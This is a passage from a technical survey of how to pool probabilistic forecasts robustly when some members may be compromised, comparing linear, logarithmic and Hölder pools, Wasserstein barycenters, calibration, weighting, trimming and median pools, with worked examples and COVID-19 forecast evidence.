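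The two pools treat zeros differently because they minimise different quantities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. Koliander and colleagues explain that the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of divergences from the pool to the members. To keep that sum finite, the pool must give zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under even one member. The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of divergences from the members to the pool, so it must give positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under any member.

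Sound members can also veto outcomes by accident. If a member estimates probabilities by counting outcomes in 1,000 simulation runs, there is about a 61 per cent chance that an event with a probability of 1 in 2,000 will never occur in those runs, and the member will then report its probability as zero. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one member, the logarithmic pool is undefined.

*Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) avoids the veto by assuming that every density is positive everywhere. It keeps the logarithmic pool because updating every member on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Positive probabilities rule out an exact veto, but an attacker can still push the pooled probability as close to zero as it likes. In the flood example, reporting one in a million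 instead of zero brings the logarithmic pool to 0.27, and reporting one in a trillion brings it to 0.02. Setting a minimum permitted probability limits the damage. If no member may report less than 0.01, the attacker can bring the pool down only to 0.70.

The Hölder pool, a rule between the linear and logarithmic pools, can also remove the veto. It raises the members' probabilities to a power α, takes their weighted average, raises that to the power 1/α and rescales the result. It equals the linear pool at α = 1 and approaches the logarithmic pool as α approaches 0. In the flood example, when an attacker reports zero, the pooled probability is 0.74 at α = 0.5 and 0.37 at α = 0.1. The Hölder pool is hard to compute for continuous quantities. Koliander and colleagues note that the rescaling constant generally has no workable formula, even when every member's distribution is normal.

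### What an average can still guarantee

Under the linear pool, the probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the members assign to that event. If the compromised members have total weight w, and the sound members' average probability is S, the pooled probability lies between (1 − w)S and (1 − w)S + w. The compromised members can therefore change it by at most w.

This bound protects large probabilities better than small ones. With w = 0.2, an attacker can lower a probability of 0.9 only to 0.72 but can raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.2, which is 200 times as high. The linear pool is therefore much better at stopping an attacker from hiding a danger that the sound members predict than at stopping a false alarm. Even a limited change can matter if a decision depends on a threshold. A city that evacuates when the probability of a flood exceeds 0.75 would evacuate on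 the sound members' 0.9 but not on the pooled 0.72.

The same reasoning applies to any quantity with fixed limits. Koliander and colleagues note that the linear pool's expected value for any function of the outcome is the weighted average of the members' expected values for it. If an insurance payout must lie between 0 and 100, an attacker with weight 0.2 can change the expected payout by at most 20. But an attacker can shift the mean of an unbounded outcome by any amount.

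Moving the attacker's mean from 11 to 1,000 shows which features of the linear pool stay bounded:

| Feature of the linear pool | Four sound members only | Attacker at 11 | Attacker at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 3.04 | 200.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.01 | 4.10 | 399.6 |
| Median | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 90 per cent quantile | 2.34 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Probability of an outcome below 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
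| Log score if the outcome is 1.05 | −0.93 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 40.2 |

An attacker with one fifth of the probability cannot move the median far. More generally, if the attacker has weight w, quantiles at levels between w and 1 − w stay within limits set by the sound members, while those outside can move without limit. A shop that stocks to the median demand forecast would order 1.37 units, while one that stocks to the 90 per cent quantile would order 1,000.

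The damage also depends on the scoring rule. The linear pool's density is always at least 80 per cent of the sound members' average density, so the attacker can reduce the log score by no more than 0.22, whatever the outcome. It can increase the CRPS without limit, because the CRPS grows with the distance to the misplaced probability. Each extra unit of distance adds 0.04, the square of the attacker's weight.

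Quantile averaging instead limits how much one member can narrow the pooled prediction. A member's 95 per cent quantile cannot lie below its 5 per cent quantile, so the narrowest interval an attacker can report has zero width. The pooled interval between any two levels is therefore at least 1 − w times as wide as the sound members' average interval, so the standard deviation in the running example cannot fall below 0.8. But the attacker can move this interval anywhere, and the bound on changes in probability no longer holds. When the attacker reports a mean of 11, the probability of an outcome below 2 falls from 0.83 to 0.15 under quantile averaging, a change of 0.68 from a member with a weight of 0.2.

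The logarithmic pool guarantees only that if a sound member gives an outcome zero probability, no attacker can raise the pooled probability above zero. Whether an average is robust therefore depends on which feature of the pooled distribution the decision uses. The linear pool may be good enough for deciding whether a probability is above one half, but it is unsafe for calculating the expected value of a loss that has no upper limit.

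### Barycenters in several dimensions

Averaging quantiles no longer works for predictions of several quantities at once, such as a position on a map, but the Wasserstein barycenter is still defined. Agueh and Carlier introduced it in this general form. Finding it usually requires solving an optimisation problem, but for circular normal distributions, which have the same standard deviation in every direction, it is another circular normal whose mean and standard deviation are the weighted averages of the members' means and standard deviations.

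For example, suppose five models predict tomorrow's position of a drifting buoy, each with a standard deviation of 10 km in every direction. Four predictions centre on the same point, and the fifth, from a compromised model, centres 300 km east and 200 km south of it. The barycenter is centred 60 km east and 40 km south of the sound models' point, still with a standard deviation of 10 km. A search team that relied on it would look about 72 km from the position the sound models predict. The linear pool would leave four fifths of the probability around that position.

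Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Robust Wasserstein barycenter*, call this sensitivity to outliers a fundamental limitation. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, prove that when the squared distance in the barycenter's definition is replaced with the distance raised to any power p greater than 1, the breakdown point is the smallest positive weight in the pool, or 1/n with equal weights. A single member can therefore move the result arbitrarily far.

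The result also covers popular variants designed to make barycenters smoother or easier to compute. Entropic barycenters add a penalty that favours more diffuse ways of moving probability mass, and may also penalise concentration in the barycenter. Sinkhorn barycenters subtract half the entropic cost of moving a distribution onto itself. Neither change helps against an attacker, because the added terms depend on the distributions' shapes, not their locations.

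In the proof, shifting the whole barycenter changes the transport cost to the members but leaves the extra terms the same. At the best position, no small shift can reduce this cost, so the members' pulls must balance. For p = 2, this makes the barycenter's mean equal to the weighted average of the members' means, so an attacker can move it arbitrarily far. Because the W2 distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means, the attacker can also move the barycenter itself arbitrarily far in W2.

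For other powers, each member's pull on the barycenter grows roughly as its distance to the power p − 1. If the attacker moved away while the barycenter stayed near the sound members, their pulls would remain limited and could not balance the attacker's. Suppose four sound members report the same distribution and a fifth reports a copy shifted by D along a line. The barycenter shifts by D/5 for p = 2, D/17 for p = 1.5 and about a millionth of D for p = 1.1. The breakdown point is the same in all three cases, but at p = 1.1 the attacker would have to report a far more extreme distribution to move the barycenter noticeably. At p = 1 the pull no longer grows with distance, and the minimiser is the Wasserstein median that Carlier and colleagues studied.

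Linearized barycenters avoid repeated optimisation by choosing a reference distribution, finding the map that turns it into each member, and averaging the maps. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues prove that linearized barycenters have the same breakdown point for p = 2 and conjecture the same for other powers above 1. Changing how the barycenter treats large distances can solve the problem, and the version in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) has a breakdown point of about one half. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues instead use medians with an added quadratic penalty.

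### Which results an attacker can reach

An attacker who can move a pooled result arbitrarily far cannot always choose it exactly. An attacker who knows the other reports can set an ordinary average of numbers to any target, but Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out that such exact control is generally impossible for Wasserstein barycenters. If even one sound member has a bounded density, so does the W2 barycenter, which means an attacker cannot concentrate all its probability on a single point.

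With circular normal distributions, the attacker can choose any mean, but the sound members' contribution to the average standard deviation sets a minimum spread. That minimum is 8 km in the buoy example, so the attacker can send the search team anywhere on the map but cannot make the search area much smaller. If every member reports a single point with no uncertainty, the minimum is zero and the attacker can choose the result exactly.

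With a logarithmic pool, by contrast, the attacker can produce any pooled distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, provided the list of outcomes is finite and every sound member also gives each outcome a positive probability. It can find the report it needs by solving the pooling formula. In the flood example, it can bring the pooled probability to 0.2 by reporting about 0.00000015.

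## Correcting, weighting and trimming miscalibrated members

A plain average ignores each member's past performance. A record of past predictions and outcomes can show which members are overconfident, biased or poor. Whoever pools the predictions can use this record to correct each member before pooling, to correct the pool afterwards, or to give more weight to members with better scores. Trimming, which discards the most extreme predictions, works without a record. Statisticians designed these methods mainly for honest members, and some of them give a hostile member more influence than a plain average would.

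### Correcting each member

The probability integral transform, which checks a member's calibration, can also correct a member that predicts a number. If F is the member's CDF and G(u) is the share of its past transform values that are at most u, the corrected CDF is G(F(x)). In the earlier example, the member predicts a standard deviation of 1, but the outcomes have a standard deviation of 2. With enough past outcomes, its corrected CDF is very close to a normal CDF with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.

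Classifiers often need only a simpler correction, temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the class probabilities by a constant T, exponentiates them, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 for one of two classes becomes 0.75. One way to choose T is to match the classifier's average confidence to its accuracy on past cases.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, calibrated pairs of classifiers on data like their training data and averaged each pair's probabilities. One classifier in each pair had ordinary training, and the other had training designed to stop it relying on cues that hold only in the training data, such as the background of a picture. Across 11 datasets, the averaged prediction was right on 90.3 per cent of cases like the training data, compared with 88.7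 per cent for the ordinary classifier and 86.8 per cent for the other. On data from a different source, such as another country, it was right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for the ordinary classifier and 72.3 per cent for the other.

Calibration matters because an overconfident member can outweigh a better-informed one. Suppose two calibrated classifiers give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, with "dog" the only alternative. Their average is 0.4, so the pool predicts dog. If the first classifier's log-odds are instead ten times too large, its 0.6 becomes 0.98, the average rises to 0.59, and the pool predicts cat.

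However, a correction learned from familiar data may not suit new data. Kumar and colleagues found that their classifiers were usually still badly miscalibrated on new data. Pooling two classifiers can still work if they are miscalibrated by about the same amount, because neither then dominates. When a misleading cue pointed to the wrong class in the new data, the pair's accuracy was between those of its two members.

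### Why a pool of calibrated members is underconfident

Correcting every member does not make their linear pool calibrated. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, credit this result to Hora and to Ranjan and Gneiting. The formula for the variance of a mixture explains it. Let D be the weighted average squared distance between the members' means and the pooled mean. Over many predictions, on average,

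pool's stated variance = members' average variance + D

squared error of pooled mean = members' average squared error − D

If the members are calibrated, their average variance equals their average squared error. Disagreement between their means adds D to the pool's variance, while averaging those means lowers the squared error by D, so the pool's stated variance is too large by 2D.

For example, suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal variables, A, B and some noise. One member observes A and predicts a normal distribution with mean A and variance 2. The other observes B and predicts a normal distribution with mean B and the same variance. Both are calibrated, but their linear pool is underconfident. Its variance averages 2.5, while the squared error of its mean averages only 1.5, and its 90 per cent intervals contain the outcome about 96 per cent of the time. Quantile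 averaging gives a variance of 2, which is still underconfident, but less so.

If both members were overconfident, with a predicted variance of 1 instead of the proper 2, the linear pool's average variance would be 1.5, which matches its actual error. Correcting each member's variance to 2 would make the pool too wide again. A linear pool therefore needs its own correction, applied last and learned from the pool's past predictions. Correcting the members first is still useful when some are much more overconfident than others.

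Correcting the pool can also magnify an attack. In the same example, the best prediction from both members' information is A + B, but the pooled mean is half of that. A correction learned from past outcomes would double the pooled mean. If one member later raised its reported mean by 10, the pooled mean would rise by 5 without the correction and by 10 with it.

### What calibrated forecasts reveal together

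*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which two calibrated forecasts together reveal much more than their average. Over 90 days, one forecaster puts the probability of rain at 1/3 for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. The other puts it at 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60.

| Days | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Linear pool | Actual share of rainy days |
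|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Calibration alone determines the last column. The second forecaster gives 2/3 only on the first 30 days, so it must rain on 20 of them. The first forecaster gives 1/3 on the first 60 days, so it must also rain on 20 of those, which leaves no rain for days 31 to 60. By the same reasoning, it rains on 20 of the last 30 days. Both forecasters give 1/3 on days 31 to 60, so any pooling rule that stays between the members' forecasts, as the mean and the median do, also gives 1/3 on those days, even though it never rains.

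Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open. Guo and colleagues then use linear programming to find the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff over all of them. If outcomes are available, it is simpler to learn what usually happens after each combination of reports.

This inference depends on every forecaster being calibrated. Suppose it rains on a third of the days in each of the first two periods and on two thirds in the last. The first forecaster is still calibrated, but the second is not. Anyone who trusted both would conclude that it never rains in the middle period, when it rains on 10 of the 30 days.

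### Does strategic behaviour make calibrated models miscalibrated?

In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) claims that calibrated models produce a biased pool when they act "strategically", meaning only that each model minimises its own expected squared error. Wang argues that if the models' estimates are positively correlated and the event is less likely than not, each model reports a probability below its own estimate, so the pool misses more events.

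The proof relies on two conflicting assumptions. The first is that each model is calibrated, so when the first model's belief is b₁, the event happens with probability b₁. The second is that the probability given all the models' beliefs is the average of those beliefs. With two models, the second assumption makes the probability given b₁ equal to the average of b₁ and the second model's expected belief given b₁. Calibration then requires that expected belief to equal b₁, and the same must hold with the models swapped. Both conditions hold only if the two models always agree, and then there is no reason for either to change its report.

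The result still fails without the calibration assumption. In the proof, the first model's report is reduced by half the difference between b₁ and the second model's expected belief. If the two models have the same average belief, this reduction averages zero. Some reports fall and others rise, so there is no systematic underestimate.

The simulations are also hard to reconcile with the theory. With five models, a correlation of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.3, Wang reports that strategic behaviour raises the share of missed events from 2.8 to 20.3 per cent, with an average bias of −0.375. If this bias is the average pooled probability minus the base rate, the average pooled probability would be negative, which is impossible. The paper's conjectured formula for the shift gives only 0.027 in the same setting. The claim is therefore not established, although a linear pool of calibrated members can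 be miscalibrated even without strategic behaviour, for the reason given earlier.

### Weighting members by past scores

The standard way to weight point forecasts comes from Bates and Granger (1969). If the members are unbiased, their formula gives the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For example, if two members have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is then 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights.

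These weights can be very sensitive to the estimated correlation. If the correlation in this example is 0.5, the less accurate member gets a weight of zero. At 0.9, the weights are 1.57 and −0.57, so the combination subtracts part of the less accurate member's forecast. An analyst with a short record cannot estimate the correlation precisely, and the resulting errors in the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

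Equal weights often beat more elaborate weights that should win with enough data, which Wang and colleagues call the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, say that researchers usually attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights, and that the problem gets worse as the pool grows.

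Another way to use the record is to drop poor members and weight the rest equally. Wang and colleagues first drop members whose accuracy varies too much, then balance the remaining members' accuracy against their diversity. They measure diversity as the average squared difference between the members' forecasts. Diversity matters because the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, D. Wang and colleagues found that their method generally improved both point forecasts and prediction intervals, but that considering diversity was not always necessary.

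Scores can also change how members behave. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, the best strategy is to exaggerate private information and give less weight to what everyone knows. A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this unless each member is paid according to its own score.

#### How a hostile member can earn weight

Some systems update the weights after every outcome. A common rule multiplies each member's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. For each prediction, the system can then choose one member at random according to the weights. With n members, T predictions, losses between 0 and 1, and η set to √(ln n/T), the system's total expected loss exceeds that of the best single member by at most 2√(T ln n). For five members and 1,000 predictions, this limit is about 80, or 0.08 per prediction.

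This guarantee limits the total loss, but it does not prevent a serious error in one important round. Suppose a compromised member predicts honestly for 1,000 rounds, with a loss 0.05 lower per round than each of the other four. Its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.65. In a linear pool, it can then change the pooled probability by up to 0.65 in the next round. A single false report hardly affects its weight. Even if the member has a loss of 1 in every later round while the others have none, it keeps more than half the weight for 15 rounds and takes about 50 to fall back to 0.20.

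Giving recent predictions more weight makes the pool react faster, but the first false report still has its full effect. Capping each member's weight limits the damage, but the pool then makes less use of a member that really is better.

Wang tested weights based on how much each member improved the pool's predictions. Ten members tried to detect an event, and the attackers always reported low probabilities to hide it:

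| Attackers among ten members | Missed events, learned weights | Missed events, trimmed mean | Missed events, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 84.5% | 92.6% |

The learned weights did best, but they had the advantage of calibration data showing how each member had performed. According to the paper, a member that always reports low probabilities scores badly on that data and so gets hardly any weight. This explanation does not apply to an attacker that behaves well until the weights are set.

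### Trimmed opinion pools

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl developed trimmed opinion pools in 2014 mainly to correct the pool's spread, not to resist attacks. Exterior trimming discards the outermost predictions and averages the rest, which narrows the pool. Interior trimming discards the innermost predictions, which widens it. According to Taylor and Taylor, exterior trimming suits underconfident forecasters and interior trimming overconfident ones. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters, exterior trimming reduced the effect of underconfident inflation forecasts, while interior trimming helped with overconfident growth forecasts.

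The two kinds of trimming have opposite effects under attack. In the running example, dropping one member from each end leaves those with means of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the linear pool has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.0. Dropping the middle three leaves those with means of 0.9 and 11, which raises the attacker's weight from one fifth to one half and gives the pool a mean of 5.95 and a standard deviation of 5.1.

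#### Ordering whole distributions or single points

To trim distributions, one has to put them in order. The mean approach sorts the members by their means and drops whole distributions. The CDF approach sorts the members separately at each value x:

1. Evaluate every member's CDF at x.
2. Sort these probabilities and discard the chosen number from each end or from the middle.
3. Average the remaining probabilities to get the pooled CDF at x.

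In the running example, the members' probabilities of an outcome below 2 are 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79 and almost 0. Exterior trimming drops 0.86 and the value near 0, then averages the rest to get 0.82. Both approaches give the same result here because every member has the same standard deviation, so the members' probabilities are in the same order at every x.

Trimming by mean and trimming by CDF can give very different results when an attacker changes the width of its distribution instead of the mean. Suppose the attacker, the fifth member, reports a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 10. The mean approach keeps the attacker, because its mean is in the middle, and drops two sound members. The pool then assigns a probability of 0.13 to outcomes above 4. The CDF approach compares the members' values at 4, discards the attacker's, and assigns those outcomes a probability of 0.002.

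Suppose at most f members are compromised. If the CDF approach discards at least f values from each end, every pooled probability lies between the lowest and highest probabilities given by the sound members. A value above all the sound ones can remain after trimming only if more than f members reported such values. The same argument applies to quantiles, but it requires more than 2f members. The mean approach does not guarantee that pooled probabilities stay within the sound members' range.

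#### Trimming intervals

Prediction intervals allow asymmetric trimming, which treats the two ends differently. For example, the average of the intervals 0 to 10, 4 to 12 and 6 to 20 runs from 3.3 to 14. Exterior trimming drops the lowest lower end and the highest upper end before averaging, which gives 5 to 11. Interior trimming drops the highest lower end and the lowest upper end, which gives 2 to 16.

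Neither version is robust, because each protects against errors in only one direction at each end of the interval. If the third member reports 1,000 to 1,001, exterior trimming drops its upper end but keeps its lower end, so the trimmed interval would start at 502 and end at 11. When the ends crossed like this, Taylor and Taylor replaced both with their midpoint, which would be 256.5 here. Discarding both the highest and the lowest value reported for each end avoids the problem.

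Earlier studies differ on which method is best. Park and Budescu found that trimming beat the mean and the median for volunteers' intervals on general-knowledge and economic questions, and that symmetric trimming worked better than asymmetric trimming. Grushka-Cockayne and Jose got the best overall results from the median and interior trimming for 95 per cent intervals from statistical models in the M4 competition. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler found that the ranking depended on whether the forecasters were underconfident or overconfident.

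### Evidence from COVID-19 forecasts

Academic and industry teams submitted weekly predictions of deaths in the United States to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Taylor and Taylor compared pooling methods using the forecasts of cumulative deaths that teams made between late April and early August 2020. Their data included forecasts from 36 teams, one to four weeks ahead, for the country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. About half the teams used compartmental models, which track how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered.

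Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from 1 to 99 per cent. The researchers trimmed and averaged these quantiles instead of CDF values. They did not weight the forecasts by past performance because teams had joined at different times and skipped some weeks or states, and only two teams had forecast every series throughout the period.

To score a quantile, they multiplied the size of the miss by the probability level if the outcome was above the quantile, and by one minus the level if it was below. For a 90 per cent quantile, an outcome 10 deaths too high costs 9, while one 10 deaths too low costs 1. The sum over the 23 quantiles approximates the CRPS up to a constant factor, and lower is better. The table groups the series by total deaths at the end of the study:

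| Method | Below 1,000 deaths (22 series) | 1,000 to 10,000 (25 series) | 10,000 or more (5 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 129 | 758 | 7,988 |
| Median | 94 | 657 | 8,531 |
| Exterior trimming, 20%, by quantile | 117 | 693 | 8,309 |
| Exterior trimming, 80%, by quantile | 92 | 658 | 8,492 |
| Exterior trimming, 60%, by mean | 97 | 662 | 8,332 |
| Interior trimming, 20%, by quantile | 150 | 833 | 8,138 |
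| Interior trimming, 80%, by quantile | 332 | 1,973 | 12,323 |
| Hub's own ensemble | 129 | 737 | 8,755 |

The median's score was 27 per cent better than the simple average's in the low-mortality group and 13 per cent better in the middle group. Heavy exterior trimming did about as well. In the high-mortality group, the simple average ranked first and the median was 7 per cent worse. Heavy interior trimming did badly in every group.

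The results for intervals were similar. For 95 per cent intervals, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The median scored 85 in the low-mortality group, less than half the simple average's 175. In the high-mortality group, interior trimming of 20 per cent was best at 11,123, followed by interior trimming of 40 per cent and the simple average at 11,872. Taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end of all the intervals was the worst method in the other two groups, scoring 843 in the low-mortality group.

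A few unusually high forecasts could explain why the ranking changed. The pooled quantiles were generally too high in the low-mortality group and too low in the high-mortality group, so high outliers would have made the average less accurate in the first group and more accurate in the second. The high-mortality group contained only five series, one of them the national total, so it is weak evidence for preferring the average when deaths are high.

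At the time, the Hub's own ensemble was also a simple average, but its organisers first screened out some forecasts. Taylor and Taylor included 30 per cent more forecasts, and their average did better than the Hub's in the high-mortality group. Screening can therefore remove useful forecasts as well as bad ones. Combining compartmental models with other types also helped. In the low-mortality group, the median scored 94 with all the teams, 109 with only compartmental models and 112 with only the other types.

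Taylor and Taylor recommended the median for the low and middle groups and the simple average for the high group. The study shows that robust pooling can improve ordinary forecasts with occasional outliers, but none of the teams was trying to mislead the Hub.

### When the past record is contaminated

Corrections and weights are only as reliable as the record used to compute them. An attacker who can alter that record can affect every later prediction without controlling any of the members.

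A simple version of conformal prediction forms a 90 per cent interval by extending a prediction on both sides by the 90 per cent quantile of past absolute errors. If a fifth of the recorded errors are false zeros, that quantile covers only (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8, or 87.5 per cent, of the genuine errors, so the intervals are too narrow. If the false errors are enormous instead, the quantile falls among them, and an attacker can make the intervals arbitrarily wide.

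Congye Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, studied whether discarding suspicious records solves the problem. Suppose a share ε of the records is contaminated, and trimming keeps a share p_c of the clean records and p_d of the contaminated ones. The contaminated share of what remains is

ε p_d / ((1 − ε) p_c + ε p_d)

If ε = 0.2 and trimming keeps 95 per cent of the clean records but only 5 per cent of the contaminated ones, contamination falls from 20 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If trimming keeps the same share of both kinds, contamination stays at 20 per cent, however many records are discarded.

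In one simulation, 20 per cent of the 320 records were contaminated. These had unusual inputs and small errors. Without trimming, nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the outcome 87.1 per cent of the time. A rule that kept 99 per cent of the clean records raised this to 89.5 per cent, close to the 89.8 per cent with only clean data. A stricter rule that kept 95 per cent of the clean records reached only 88.6 per cent. Both rules removed nearly all the contamination, but the stricter one also discarded more clean records with large errors, which made the intervals narrower.

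In another simulation, the contaminated records looked like the clean ones, and coverage stayed at 87.5 per cent after trimming. Wang also mixed census records from Texas, New York and Florida into data meant to represent California. Common methods for detecting unusual records could not separate the states. Trimming changed average coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points, but coverage was already close to 90 per cent, so there was little to improve.

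These results assume that the contamination was not designed with knowledge of the records or the trimming rule. An attacker who knows the rule could insert records with ordinary inputs and false outcomes, which a rule based only on inputs cannot detect. In general, contaminated records alone, however many, cannot establish how often the intervals will contain genuine outcomes, so a guarantee needs outside information, such as a separate sample of verified outcomes.

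### When every member shares a fault

Like averaging, trimming cannot remove an error that all the members share. In the high-mortality group of the COVID-19 study, for example, the simple average, the median and the trimmed pools that Taylor and Taylor checked for interval calibration all put the 25, 75 and 97.5 per cent quantiles too low.

A correction learned from past outcomes removes a shared bias only while the bias stays the same, and it becomes harmful if the members' errors change direction. Without outcomes, a pool can discard the only member that is right. If the member predicting 11 in the running example reflects information that the other four lack, exterior trimming removes its forecast completely, whereas the linear pool would still give it one fifth of the probability.

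## Medians for predictions of a single number

Exterior trimming leaves the median when it discards every value except the middle one. A median pool takes the median at every point of the distribution. As long as fewer than half the members are compromised, every pooled quantile stays within the range of the sound members' quantiles, and nobody has to estimate how many are compromised.

### Two ways to take the median

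Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, proposed taking the median of the members' cumulative probabilities at each value x:

F(x) = median(F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x))

The alternative is to take the median of their quantiles at each probability level t:

Q(t) = median(Q₁(t), …, Qₙ(t))

In the running example, the median of the members' probabilities of an outcome below 2 is 0.82. The members' 90 per cent quantiles are 2.18, 2.28, 2.38, 2.48 and 12.28, so the pooled quantile is 2.38. Both results come from the same distribution, a normal with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 1. Taking the median of probabilities is convenient when members report probabilities for fixed thresholds, and taking the median of quantiles is convenient when they report quantiles. If they send equal-sized batches of samples, one can sort each batch, as for quantile averaging, and take the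 median at each rank instead of the mean.

The two formulas agree because both give a Wasserstein median, a distribution that minimises the weighted sum of W1 distances to the members. W1 is the area between two CDFs, so the sum of distances adds up the gaps |F(x) − Fᵢ(x)| over all x. At each x, the median of the members' values minimises the sum of these gaps. The resulting curve never falls, as a CDF requires, because no member's CDF falls as x increases. The same reasoning works for quantiles, because W1 is also the average gap between quantiles. Carlier and colleagues prove that a distribution is a Wasserstein median exactly when its CDF is a median of the members' CDFs at every x, and exactly when its quantile function is a median of theirs at every level.

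### Pools with an even number of members

A list with an even number of values has two middle values, and any value between them is a median. Carlier and colleagues show that the Wasserstein median is unique if no group of members holds exactly half the total weight. With equal weights, this condition holds when the number of members is odd. Otherwise there are many Wasserstein medians, and the two formulas can give different ones.

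Suppose four equally weighted members report normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0, 1, 10 and 11. Averaging the two middle CDFs at each x gives an equal mixture of the distributions centred on 1 and 10. Carlier and colleagues call this a vertical selection, because it combines the CDFs along the vertical axis of their graph. Averaging the two middle quantiles at each level gives a horizontal selection, which here is a normal distribution with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1. It puts 95 per cent of its probability between 3.5 and 7.5, where each member puts less than 1 per cent.

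Both selections have the same total W1 distance to the members, so the choice between them must depend on other properties. If every member has a density, the vertical selection's density at each point lies between the members' lowest and highest densities there. It therefore never makes an outcome more likely than every member does, but it can leave a gap between two peaks. The horizontal selection leaves no gap if no member's distribution has one. When two pairs of members disagree this much, either pair may be wrong, and two separate peaks at least show the disagreement.

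### The sound members' range

Because the sound members hold more than half the weight, the pooled 90 per cent quantile lies within the range of their 90 per cent quantiles. If it were higher than all of theirs, more than half the weight would lie below it, and it could not be a median. For the same reason, it cannot be lower than all of theirs. This holds at every quantile level, whatever the compromised members report and however closely they cooperate. It also holds for both selections in a pool with an even number of members, and for CDFs. For example, if the sound members' probabilities of a river staying below its banks range from 0.7 to 0.8, the pooled probability is also between 0.7 and 0.8.

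The running example shows how much influence remains. When all the members report the same shape at different locations, the Wasserstein median has that shape at the median location. Replacing sound members with compromised ones, starting with the lowest, gives these pooled means:

| Members' means | Median | Average | Median if attackers report 1,000 | Average if attackers report 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
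| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 11 | 1.1 | 3.04 | 1.1 | 200.8 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 11, 11 | 1.2 | 5.06 | 1.2 | 400.7 |
| 1.1, 1.2, 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 7.06 | 1,000 | 600.5 |

One attacker moves the median from 1.05, the midpoint of the four sound members, to 1.1. Two attackers move it from 1.1, the median of the three remaining sound members, to 1.2. Reporting a larger number does not move the median further unless there are at least three attackers. The median is then worse than the average because it equals the number they report.

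The attackers' influence is small here only because the sound members nearly agree. If three sound members reported means of 1, 4 and 9, two attackers could put the pooled mean anywhere from 1 to 9, and no one could tell from the result that they had manipulated it.

Carlier and colleagues show that if no member's quantile at a given level changes by more than some amount, the pooled quantile at that level changes by no more than that amount. So if members round their quantiles to the nearest whole number, rounding shifts each pooled quantile by at most half a unit.

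### Intervals and densities

The guarantee covers each quantile and each cumulative probability separately, so the pooled interval can still be narrower or wider than every sound member's. Suppose two sound members report 90 per cent intervals of 0 to 10 and 5 to 15, and an attacker predicts exactly 7.5. The medians of the lower and upper ends are 5 and 10, so the pooled interval is half as wide as either sound member's. If the attacker instead reports −100 to 100, the pooled interval runs from 0 to 15.

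An attacker can also make the pool give zero probability to a range of outcomes. In the running example, suppose the fifth member puts half its probability at −100 and half at 100, so its CDF is 0.5 everywhere in between. For any x from 1.0 to 1.1, two sound members' CDFs are at least 0.5 and the other two are at most 0.5, so the median is exactly 0.5. The pooled CDF is therefore flat over this interval and gives it zero probability, although each sound member gives it about 4 per cent. If the outcome is 1.05, the log score is minus infinity. Under the linear pool, the attacker could lower the log score by at most 0.22.

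The gap worsens the CRPS only slightly, because the missing probability has moved by no more than 0.1. The size of such a gap also depends on how much the sound members disagree, and there is no gap if they report identical distributions. A median pool is therefore safer for decisions about thresholds than about narrow ranges, and anyone using the log score should first smooth the pool's density.

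### The cost when every member is sound

If 100 members have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the error of their median has one of about 0.125. An average of about 64 members would therefore be as accurate as the median of all 100. When the members' CDFs do not cross, as in the running example, the median pool equals the middle member's report, and the other four members affect it only through which side of that report they are on.

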